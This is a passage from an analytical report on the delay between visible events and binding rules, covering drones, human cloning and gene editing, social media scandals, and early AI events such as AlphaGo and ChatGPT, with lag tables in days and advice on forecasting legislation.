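The attack may have mattered most by protecting the bill from amendments. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that its powers were too broad, and the day before the president signed it, Weaver still thought it necessary to argue for keeping them. An attack on a head of state makes it harder for legislators to remove such powers. But a forecaster who had read the Senate's calendar in July would already have given the bill good odds of passing that year, and the attack should have raised those odds only a little.

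### Gatwick and the wider no-fly zone

London's Gatwick airport suspended flights for 30 hours after people reported drones near the runway on 19 December 2018, disrupting the journeys of 140,000 passengers. Sussex Police received 129 reports, 109 of them from witnesses they considered credible, but ruled out 96 people of interest and never identified a culprit, according to BBC News' *Gatwick Airport drone attack*.

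On 13 March 2019 a larger no-fly zone came into force around British airports, replacing one that reached one kilometre from the airport's boundary. The new zone covered the area that air traffic controllers manage around an airport, typically about four kilometres in radius, plus strips extending five kilometres from the ends of each runway.

Here too the work was well under way. The government had created the one-kilometre zone in May 2018 and called it a first step. It then held a public consultation from July to September, which ended three months before Gatwick and received 5,061 responses. Airports and airlines asked for a larger zone, and some cited the angle at which aircraft land. A landing aircraft usually descends at three degrees, so it drops below 400 feet, the height to which anyone could legally fly a drone, a little over two kilometres before touchdown. A one-kilometre zone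 could therefore leave a stretch where a legal drone and an airliner might meet.

The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Air Navigation (Amendment) Order 2019* (2019) states that the incidents at Gatwick and Heathrow "reinforced the need" for protection. "Reinforced" seems accurate, since the restricted zone around airports would probably have grown without Gatwick, perhaps some months later. The larger zone would not have stopped whoever was responsible, because flying a drone at Gatwick was already illegal.

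Ministers could act in 84 days because the Civil Aviation Act 1982 lets the government regulate flying by order, without a new act of Parliament. An order of this type takes effect unless Parliament objects.

New police powers took much longer. On 20 February 2019, the day the order went before Parliament, ministers also promised a drones bill. Their statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2019), mentions powers to search people near airports and, with a warrant, to read the data stored on a drone. The bill became law on 29 April 2021 and gave the police powers to order a drone to land, to stop and search, and to issue fixed penalties, according to the UK Government's *Bill to modernise airspace and tackle illegal use of unmanned aircraft* (2021). A general election and a pandemic came in between, so Parliament's ordinary pace explains only part of the delay. Still, the same government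 made two binding rules on drones after the same event, one in 84 days and the other in 862.

### New Jersey and the slow spread of counter-drone powers

From 18 November 2024 people in New Jersey, and soon in neighbouring states, reported unexplained lights and large drones at night. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips. On 16 December four federal agencies concluded that people had been seeing lawful drones, ordinary planes, helicopters and stars. Two days later the FAA used its existing authority to temporarily ban drone flights over parts of New Jersey.

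Congress held a hearing quickly but was slow to legislate. The counter-drone powers of 2018 were temporary and limited to federal officers. Since 2022 Congress had been renewing them for short periods, while the Biden administration asked it to extend them to state and local police. On 18 December 2024 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, tried to pass a bill making that extension without a formal vote. A single objection, from the Republican Rand Paul over surveillance, stopped it. Although the public was frightened and a bill was already drafted, the chance to pass it seemed to have gone thirty days after the first sighting.

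The bill's substance nevertheless became law on 18 December 2025, a year after Paul's objection, as part of the annual defence act. The new provisions, called the SAFER SKIES Act, let state, local and tribal police track and bring down drones that pose a credible threat to certain sites and events. The White House's *Protecting America's Airspace* (2025) describes the change as a historic milestone and reports that the government had awarded $250 million in counter-drone grants.

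The New Jersey drone sightings probably weren't the main reason for the bill's new anti-drone powers. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Policy Bill Would Give DHS, DOJ New Anti-Drone Authority* (2025) describes months of lobbying by sports leagues and police groups, and the United States was about to host matches in the 2026 football World Cup. The tournament gave Congress a deadline, which the sightings had not. The sightings probably made the lobbyists' work easier, but it is hard to determine their effect beyond that.

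Few police forces have gained the counter-drone powers so far. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security issued an interim rule in July 2026, and the Federal Communications Commission loosened its radio rules to match, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Officers must first train at a single FBI centre in Huntsville, Alabama. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, complained that only 46 agencies had received training by July. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies. In October, 29 governors from both parties asked for more training places, according to Walsh (2026) in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*.

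On 9 November 2026, the Department of Transportation announced an agreement among federal agencies on how to choose and deploy counter-drone equipment. By then the war with Iran had given officials a more pressing reason to worry about drones, and Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) draws no link to the New Jersey sightings. Two years after the sightings, too many other causes are at work to sensibly attribute a new measure to them.

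### Dolly and the cloning ban that never passed

The precedent for gene editing is Dolly the sheep, which scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh cloned from a cell of an adult animal. The news broke on 22 February 1997. Dolly was purely a capability demonstration, and people were alarmed by the prospect of human cloning.

| Cloning and gene-editing event | Response | Date | Lag in days |
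|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, news of 22 February 1997 | US president bars federal money for cloning people | 4 March 1997 | 10 |
| | House hearing | 5 March 1997 | 11 |
| | President sends Congress a bill | 9 June 1997 | 107 |
| | Federal ban on human cloning | None by December 2026 | More than 10,800 (right-censored) |
| First paper on edited human embryos, 18 April 2015 | House hearing | 16 June 2015 | 59 |
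| | Spending rider blocks clinical trials | 18 December 2015 | 244 |
| He Jiankui's edited babies, news of 25 November 2018 | Chinese health officials order an investigation | 26 November 2018 | 1 |
| | China publishes draft rules | 26 February 2019 | 93 |
| | World Health Organization committee first meets | 18 March 2019 | 113 |
| | Court imprisons He under existing law | 30 December 2019 | 400 |
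| | China enacts Civil Code | 28 May 2020 | 550 |
| | China enacts new criminal offence | 26 December 2020 | 762 |
| | Criminal offence in force | 1 March 2021 | 827 |
| | World Health Organization issues recommendations | 12 July 2021 | 960 |
| | New US statute | None by December 2026 | More than 2,900 (right-censored) |

President Clinton took ten days to bar the use of federal money for cloning human beings. He didn't need a vote in Congress because a president can direct how agencies spend their grants. The order did not cover private clinics or privately funded laboratories, so Clinton could only ask them to hold back voluntarily. He also gave a national ethics commission 90 days to study the question. In June the commission recommended a ban on creating a child by cloning, which would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Clinton then sent Congress a bill.

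Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloned babies, yet a ban failed. Opponents of abortion wanted to outlaw the cloning of any human embryo, including for research, while many scientists and patient groups wanted to outlaw only the birth of a cloned child, and each side preferred no law to the other's. In February 1998 the Senate voted 42 to 54 against moving forward with the broader ban. The House passed versions of it in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. With no ban in place, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, asserted in 1998 that its existing powers covered attempts to clone a person.

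Britain did ban reproductive cloning, but only after a judge ruled in November 2001 that the law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. Parliament passed the ban within three weeks of the ruling, almost five years after Dolly the sheep was announced. There was already agreement in Britain that reproductive cloning should be illegal, so nobody wanted to defend the gap in the law that the ruling exposed.

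A forecaster in March 1997 who saw the hearings, the presidential order and the near-unanimous disgust might well have put the chance of a federal ban at 80 percent. But the order was weak evidence that a ban would follow, because the president could issue it without settling the dispute over embryo research.

### Edited embryos and a spending rider

On 18 April 2015 a team led by Junjiu Huang at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first paper on editing the genes of human embryos. They used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to repair a gene that causes an inherited blood disorder. Fertility clinics had rejected the embryos, which could not have developed into babies. The results mostly showed how far the method was from being usable. Of 86 embryos, 71 survived and the team tested 54. CRISPR had cut the gene in 28 of those, and only four carried the intended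 repair. It had also made unintended cuts elsewhere.

By the end of the month, the head of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had said the agency would not fund embryo editing. Since 1996, Congress had already barred federal money for research that destroys embryos.

Congress then went further. In June 2015 House members added a rider, a clause unrelated to a bill's main purpose, to the spending bill for agriculture and the FDA. It became section 749 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016, which Obama signed on 18 December. To test a treatment on people in the United States, a company must file an application with the FDA, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives it unless officials object. The rider bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application that involves a deliberately created or modified embryo with a heritable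 change. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never start, and anyone who ran the trial anyway would be breaking the ordinary law on untested medicines.

Formally, the rider only limits how an agency spends its budget, but in effect it forbids such trials, including privately funded ones. It therefore counts as a binding rule, though a forecaster watching for a "gene-editing bill" could easily have missed it. Some clinics hoped to spare children an inherited disease by replacing faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The rider blocks this treatment too because the change is heritable, although the treatment had little to do with the Chinese experiment.

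The timing supports a causal link better than it does in most of the drone cases, because the rider followed the paper by two months and no rule was already scheduled. An older rider on embryo research did provide a model, however. The new rider's weakness is that it lapses with each spending law. Congress has renewed it each time, though in May 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft before the full committee put it back.

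### He Jiankui and Chinese criminal law

That attempt came six months after journalists reported, on 25 November 2018, that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells, in embryos whose fathers had the virus. Doctors can already prevent infection in such cases without editing genes. A third child was born the following year.

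Chinese health officials ordered an investigation the next day, and the government soon told those involved to stop work. Health ministry standards from 2003 already forbade manipulating the genes of embryos for reproduction, but they carried no serious penalty, so prosecutors used the general offence of practising medicine without a licence. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison, the maximum for the basic offence, and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Enforcement came before the new law, reversing the order of the response stages.

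China passed its new law on gene editing as part of larger legislative projects. It was already compiling its first Civil Code, and in April 2019 legislators added an article on research with human genes and embryos. The article requires such research to follow the law and not to endanger health or violate ethics. This wording is vague, and the article contains no penalty of its own. The criminal provision, part of a package of amendments that legislators adopted on 26 December 2020, is much more precise. It punishes implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with sentences of up to three years in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones.

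The Civil Code and some set of criminal amendments would have passed in 2020 anyway, but the amendments would probably not have included an offence that describes He Jiankui's conduct almost exactly. Here the event seems to have determined the law's content but not its date, which followed the legislative calendar.

The draft rules of February 2019 took longest to lead to a regulation in force. They would have required central government approval for high-risk techniques such as gene editing. The premier signed a successor, a general regulation on clinical research with new biomedical technologies, only in September 2025. It came into force on 1 May 2026, 2,714 days (nearly seven and a half years) after the announcement. A draft that appears within 93 days is evidence that officials want to be seen to act, but the date of the final text needs a separate forecast.

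The World Health Organization, which has no power to punish anyone, set up an expert committee that first met in March 2019. The committee's July 2021 recommendations covered a public registry of trials, ways to report illegal work and advice on national oversight. In the United States, senators from both parties introduced a resolution in July 2019 calling for international standards, but the Senate did not adopt it. Congress passed no new statute, perhaps because the 2015 rider, though a stopgap, already blocked clinical trials.

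### Aircraft and embryos

Regulators in Britain and the United States already had authority over aircraft, including drones, and used it to write binding drone rules in 84 and 324 days, respectively. They ran into trouble where that authority ended. Congress had barred the FAA from regulating hobbyists, and police could not act against drones without a new statute.

No American agency had comparable power over embryos. The quick measures therefore concerned funding, which presidents and agency heads control directly and Congress must legislate on every year. Only China responded with a criminal law specific to the technology, and a Chinese court had already imprisoned the offender under an older law.

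In the American cases, Congress made every statutory change through a bill it had to pass for other reasons. It put drone registration for hobbyists and counter-drone powers for local police in defence acts, federal counter-drone powers in the FAA renewal, and the block on embryo trials in a spending act. The cloning bills were all standalone, and all failed. After the next event, forecasters could therefore check which large bill is due within the year and whether someone has a clause ready to add to it.

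## What followed the best-known social media scandals?

Unlike drones and embryos, social media produced scandals over many years, on services that most voters used. This repeated attention was not enough to produce law in the United States, which by October 2026 had neither a general privacy law nor a law on children's safety online. By then Britain, Australia and the European Union, whose politicians watched much the same scandals, had all passed broad laws on online platforms.

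| Social media event | Response | Date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, news of 17 March 2018 | Senate questions Facebook's chief executive | 10 April 2018 | 24 |
| | California enacts privacy law | 28 June 2018 | 103 |
| | US regulator announces $5 billion penalty | 24 July 2019 | 494 |
| | California law in force | 1 January 2020 | 655 |
| | General federal privacy law | None by October 2026 | More than 3,100 (right-censored) |
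| Christchurch attack, 15 March 2019 | New Zealand's censor bans the video | 18 March 2019 | 3 |
| | Australia enacts law on violent material | 5 April 2019 | 21 |
| | Governments and companies adopt the Christchurch Call | 15 May 2019 | 61 |
| | European Union adopts rules on terrorist content | 29 April 2021 | 776 |
| Death of Molly Russell, news of 22 January 2019 | UK government publishes its plan for a law | 8 April 2019 | 76 |
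| | Online Safety Act | 26 October 2023 | 1,738 |
| | Duties to protect children in force | 25 July 2025 | 2,376 |
| Haugen documents, news of 13 September 2021 | Senate hears Frances Haugen | 5 October 2021 | 22 |
| | Kids Online Safety Act introduced | 16 February 2022 | 156 |
| | European Union adopts Digital Services Act | 19 October 2022 | 401 |
| | Senate passes Kids Online Safety Act | 30 July 2024 | 1,051 |
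| | House passes a rival version | 29 June 2026 | 1,750 |
| | Federal law on children's safety online | None by 9 October 2026 | More than 1,850 (right-censored) |

### Cambridge Analytica and the ballot in California

On 17 March 2018 the *New York Times* and the London *Observer* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from an academic's personality quiz, which collected it from the people who took the quiz and from their friends, who didn't know about it. *The Guardian* had reported much of this in December 2015, when the firm was working for Senator Ted Cruz, but Congress took no notice. By 2018 Trump was president, and a former employee of the firm, Christopher Wylie, was willing to tell the story on camera.

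Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified in the Senate 24 days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke and in the House a day later. Members of Congress introduced privacy bills that spring, but none passed.

California passed a privacy law 103 days after the scandal broke, but the scandal was only part of the reason. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had already spent months and a good deal of his own money on a privacy initiative for the November 2018 ballot. If Californian voters pass an initiative, the legislature can't amend it without their approval unless the initiative allows it. Technology companies therefore had a strong reason to prefer an ordinary statute, which they could lobby to change. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by 28 June, the last day for withdrawal. Legislators put the text into an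 old bill a week before the deadline. Both houses passed it with no votes against, and the governor signed it the same day.

The scandal did contribute to the act. Facebook had been funding the campaign against the initiative and stopped in April, the day after Zuckerberg's Senate hearing. The act's preamble cites Cambridge Analytica and the hearings, and says that as a result "our desire for privacy controls and transparency in data practices is heightened". But the ballot schedule determined when the act passed, and Mactaggart's draft supplied most of its content, including people's rights to see the data a company holds on them, have it deleted and forbid its sale.

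The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, didn't need a new law to punish Facebook. It usually can't fine a company for a first privacy offence, but Facebook had been under an FTC order since 2012 that forbade it to mislead users about privacy. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking that order, and could have done much less to a company that wasn't under one.

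The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and set its starting date then, so the regulation was not a response to the Cambridge Analytica story, although it took effect 69 days after the story broke. Britain's data regulator could not apply the new rules to earlier conduct, so it fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law.

Congress came closest to a general privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the floor. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californian politicians objected that it would override their state's stronger protections. The California law that followed the scandal thus became one of the obstacles to a federal law, so a forecaster would have been wrong to treat it as a first step towards one.

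### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 an Australian gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. Within three days, New Zealand's chief censor used existing authority to ban the video, making it a crime to possess or share it.

Australia created a new offence in three weeks. The Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act covers recordings of murder, attempted murder, terrorism, torture, rape and violent kidnapping made by the perpetrator or an accomplice. A company that hosts such material and does not remove it "expeditiously" risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, and an individual risks three years in prison. The government brought the bill to the Senate on 3 April, and the House passed it on 4 April, Parliament's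 last sitting day before a general election, without any committee having examined it. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the country's lawyers, objected to the haste. The opposition criticised the drafting but voted for the bill.

New Zealand's prime minister Jacinda Ardern and France's president Emmanuel Macron launched the Christchurch Call in Paris 61 days after the Christchurch attack. In this non-binding agreement, governments and technology companies promised to work against terrorist content online. The United States declined to sign, citing free speech, but joined two years later. Ardern's government banned most semi-automatic weapons within four weeks of the attack, but its law on removing online content passed only in late 2021.

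The European Union's rules, which require platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, had been in negotiation since September 2018. The Christchurch attack gave supporters of the rules an argument, but they still took more than two years after the attack to pass.

### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, killed herself on 21 November 2017. Few people outside her family knew why the case mattered until 22 January 2019, when the BBC broadcast an interview with her father. He had found that Instagram and other services had been showing her large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm. The Online Safety Act became law 2,165 days after her death and 1,738 days after the interview. The interview is the better starting point because the case could not put pressure on the government before the public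 had heard of it.

Ministers published their plan for a new law 76 days after the interview, but the government had already promised legislation in May 2018. It had issued a first consultation paper on internet safety in October 2017, six weeks before Molly died. Work on the plan then continued under four prime ministers and through a pandemic. The government published a draft bill in 2021, and there was a long fight over whether platforms should have to deal with material that is harmful to adults but legal. Ministers dropped that requirement in November 2022.

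The inquest probably did more for the bill than the initial publicity. On 30 September 2022 the coroner found that online content had contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way". The bill had stalled amid changes of government. Her father became one of the bill's best-known advocates, and ministers strengthened the parts on children and weakened those on adults. Under the resulting act, platforms must assess the risks to children and keep them from seeing material that encourages suicide or self-harm. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

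Britain would probably have passed some online safety law at about the same pace without this case, but the case may explain why the protections for children survived.

### The Haugen documents and the Kids Online Safety Act

On 13 September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on internal Facebook documents, some of which contained company research that linked Instagram to worse body image among teenage girls. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, revealed on 3 October that she had copied the documents, and testified in the Senate two days later.

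When the leak came out, the European Union was already considering a broad bill, the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission had proposed it in December 2020. Haugen addressed the European Parliament in November 2021, and the act passed 401 days after the first article. American senators had no comparable bill in progress. Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) five months after the leak. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression.

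The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, in a package with a children's privacy bill. The House never voted on it, and the bill expired with that Congress. House Republicans then rewrote it, partly to protect it from legal challenges. By March 2026 they had made at least three attempts in two years, according to The Washington Times (2026).

On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Its version of KOSA omits the duty of care and instead asks platforms for "reasonable policies" on a shorter list of harms. The compromise behind the vote left states free to pass stricter laws (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). KOSA's Senate sponsors opposed the package, and on 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced their bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’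 Online Safety Bills*, 2026).

Blumenthal then asked the full Senate to pass KOSA without a formal vote, and Rand Paul objected, as he had to the counter-drone bill in 2024. Negotiators had not agreed on a text by 9 October, and members in each chamber described the duty of care as a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Supporters hoped for a compromise after the November elections. The bill will expire a second time if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

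In June 2026 the White House offered to support KOSA and other online safety measures if Congress passed a law blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Forecasters of AI regulation therefore have a reason to watch KOSA, since the same vote could tighten the rules for social media and loosen them for AI.

KOSA resembles the cloning ban of the 1990s. Nearly every legislator supports the aim and each chamber has voted for a bill, but disagreement over one provision has left the law unchanged. The 91 votes in the Senate were poor evidence of what the House would do.

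States passed their own laws without waiting for Congress. California passed a law on the design of services that children use in September 2022, a year after the leak, and Utah restricted minors' accounts in March 2023. Federal judges blocked California's law and several similar ones on free speech grounds. As a result, many of these laws were not enforced. Lawsuits under existing law got further. More than forty states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in October 2023 over harm to children. By 2026, Connecticut was due to receive money from a settlement with Meta, but Congress had still not passed KOSA (Hagen, 2026, *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*).

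### Australia's minimum age and its imitators

The most widely copied social media law, Australia's, followed a book rather than a scandal. In 2024 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health and proposes keeping under-16s off social media. After his wife read the book, the premier of South Australia took up the proposal. Newspapers campaigned for it, and on 10 September 2024 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a national law.

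Parliament received the bill on 21 November and gave the public one day to comment. The Senate passed it with amendments late on 28 November, and the House agreed to them the next day. The bill received royal assent on 10 December. This explains why Khaleej Times' *From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access* (2026) dates the law to November, while Fortune (2025) dates it to December. The answer to a forecasting question with a deadline of 30 November would have depended on whether "enacted" meant the vote or the assent.

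Since 10 December 2025, Australia's law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms face fines of up to about 50 million Australian dollars, but the law doesn't punish children or parents. In the first few months, more than 80 percent of under-16s kept using social media accounts, according to government research and a medical journal study cited in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026).

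Other governments acted without waiting for those results. France's National Assembly voted for a social media ban for under-15s on 27 January 2026, 48 days after the Australian duties began. According to the Lisbon Council's *Where is the European Union heading*, Turkey's parliament passed one on 23 April and published it on 1 May, to take effect six months later. The United Arab Emirates followed in June. Greece has announced a ban from 1 January 2027.

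Announcements were much more common than laws. By mid-October 2026 Perrino counted more than 60 countries that were formally exploring restrictions, eleven that had passed or implemented them, and seven with a ban in operation. Some of the eleven acted for political or national security reasons as well as for children's safety. Denmark announced a plan in November 2025 but was still not among the eleven in mid-October 2026. Malaysia postponed its ban from June 2026 to January 2027 after companies declined to carry out the identity checks. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have rejected or opposed a full ban.

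Sources differ on which countries have enacted laws. TechSpot reported that France's law had passed in July, but France is missing from Perrino's list. Britain is on the list, although its ban for under-16s, announced on 15 June, was still a proposal when Addleshaw Goddard's *UK lessons from Australia and France* described it. Official gazettes are a better source for scoring forecasts about these countries.

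If Perrino's figures are right, about one in six of the countries that showed formal interest had passed or implemented a measure, and about one in nine had a working ban. These rates will rise, since many of the countries have not finished the process. They are already much higher than the 2 percent passage rate for a typical bill in Congress, partly because many of these governments control their legislatures and partly because they could copy an existing model.

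### What an observer could have expected

The fastest laws were mostly narrow. Australia's 2019 offence covers one kind of recording, and its minimum age law imposes one main duty on a defined group of companies. Congress has followed the same pattern when it has acted at all. In 2024 it took 50 days to require TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, by attaching the measure to a foreign aid package, and in 2025 it passed a law on sexual deepfakes. The laws that give a regulator general oversight of platforms took years from proposal to passage, about two in the European Union and more than four in Britain. California's privacy act is the exception. It is broad but passed quickly because of the ballot deadline.

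On the day of each event, an observer could have looked up what was already in progress.

| Day of the event | What was already public | What followed | Could an observer have expected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Signatures being collected for a Californian privacy initiative | California's privacy act | Yes, a privacy law by the end of the year, though probably by ballot |
| Cambridge Analytica | The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook | $5 billion penalty | A penalty, but not its size |
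| Christchurch | No draft, and an Australian election within about two months | Australia's law on violent material | No |
| Molly Russell interview | A government promise to legislate | Online Safety Act | Yes, but not the date |
| Haugen documents | A European bill nine months old | Digital Services Act | Yes |
| Haugen documents | No American bill close to passing | Hearings, then a stalled bill | Yes, given Congress's record on privacy |

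The size of the penalty surprised nearly everyone, because the FTC's largest previous penalty for violating such an order was $22.5 million, against Google in 2012. The method's one real failure is the Australian law of 2019. Someone who checked only for existing drafts would have put the law's chances of passing near zero, and would have missed that a government facing an election could write a short criminal offence in days and count on the opposition not to resist it.

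The right document is easier to find once one knows which law passed. An observer in March 2018 would also have found several other privacy proposals that went nowhere, and the table does not show how often promising drafts fail. The four scandals are also famous partly because of what followed them. In September 2018, six months after the Cambridge Analytica story, Facebook disclosed that attackers had taken data from about 29 million accounts. The breach made headlines for about a week, and no new law followed. Ireland's data regulator fined the company €251 million in December 2024 under rules that predated the breach.

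## What followed visible AI events from 2016 to early 2026?

When the first of these events happened, almost no government had a law written for AI, so officials spent money, used older powers or waited. The tables count lags as before and add a column showing what later happened to each measure, because several of the quickest did not last.

| Capability demonstration | Response | Date | Lag in days | Later fate |
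|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | South Korea announces AI fund | 17 March 2016 | 2 | Later governments added to it |
| | China issues national AI plan | 20 July 2017 | 492 | Targets run to 2030 |
| GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | No government measure | None | None | Developer released the full model in November 2019 |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Italy restricts OpenAI's use of data | 30 March 2023 | 120 | Service back after 29 days |
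| | China publishes draft rules | 11 April 2023 | 132 | Softened before adoption |
| | US Senate hears OpenAI's chief executive | 16 May 2023 | 167 | No statute |
| | China issues final rules | 10 July 2023 | 222 | In force on 15 August 2023 (258 days) |
| | US executive order | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| | Political agreement on EU AI Act | 8 December 2023 | 373 | Duties phased in from 2025 |
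| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | Italy restricts DeepSeek's use of data | 30 January 2025 | 10 | Still in place in March 2026 |
| | Australia bans it from government devices | 4 February 2025 | 15 | Binds officials, not the company |
| | US defence act bars it from the military | 18 December 2025 | 332 | Part of an annual act |

### Before ChatGPT

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul in March 2016. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) reports that two days after the match, the government announced it would invest 1 trillion won (about $863 million) in AI by 2020. The plan included a research centre with Samsung, LG, Naver and Hyundai. President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with persuading the country that AI mattered. The World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy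 to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* likewise describes the science ministry's AI strategy as a response to soaring public attention. Officials could hardly have drawn up a plan of that size in two days, so the match probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to invest.

It is harder to tell when China's response began. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) says the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its plan to lead the world in AI on 20 July 2017. That was 492 days after Lee's defeat but only 54 after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government thought the defeats had played a role, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Quartz. But in February 2017, three months before Ke lost, the country's economic planning agency agreed to fund a deep-learning laboratory led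 by the search company Baidu.

Neither government imposed any restrictions. South Korea passed its first general AI law in December 2024, much too late to be a response to the Go match.

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, is the clearest case of a demonstration that led only its developer to act. OpenAI withheld the full model, citing the risk of fake news and spam, and released larger versions in stages until 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. The episode got worldwide coverage and started a long argument among researchers about publication. No government issued a rule in response. Congress's closest response was a June 2019 hearing on deepfakes, where OpenAI's policy director testified.

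Smaller controversies sometimes changed policy in these years. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) cites the pushback against an algorithm for sorting British visa applications, an Illinois law on AI analysis of job interviews, and a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves in some circumstances. Stix and Maas chose these as examples of incidents that drove policy, so they cannot show how often incidents do so.

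### ChatGPT and existing powers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first binding response came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which already had the power under the General Data Protection Regulation to stop a company from processing personal data. Its president used that power against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, under an urgency procedure that let him act before the board met.

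Counting the 120 days from the launch makes him look slower than he was. On 20 March, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and he issued his order ten days later. The measured lag is therefore twelve times as long if a researcher classifies the order as a response to a "capability demonstration" rather than to an "incident".

The word "ban" can also mislead forecasters. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order covered the processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI itself then blocked access. The Garante per la Protezione dei Dati Personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI, by 30 April, to publish a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, offer correction or deletion, stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and ask users their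 age. A publicity campaign and a plan for proper age checks could follow later. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, 1,204 days after ChatGPT's launch. According to PPC Land (2026), the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and under EU rules the regulator in a company's main European base takes the lead. Spanish, Polish, French and German authorities had also opened cases in 2023, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists no final decision by any of them on ChatGPT's launch. The paper still credits the Garante's 2023 order with real changes to the product within weeks. For ChatGPT in Italy, whether a regulator would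 act and whether a penalty would survive were separate forecasting questions with opposite answers.

China published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and final ones on 10 July, a pace that The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) described as unusually fast. The authorities could model the new rules on their 2022 regulation of recommendation algorithms and on the rules for "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated media, that they had adopted days before ChatGPT's release.

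The final text was considerably milder than the draft. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attribute several changes to comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. The draft required developers to ensure that training data was true and accurate, whereas the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve it. The final version also dropped fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which left suspension of the service as the main penalty in the measures themselves, and it exempted companies that use generative AI only internally. Services able to influence public opinion must still pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By 4 September eleven companies had reportedly registered and received approval. Someone who predicted in April that China would have binding rules by the end of the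 summer would have been right, but might have been wrong about almost every clause that industry disliked.

### The US order and its revocation

Congress held hearings on ChatGPT but passed no legislation in response. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order assigned more than 100 actions to over 50 federal bodies, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024).

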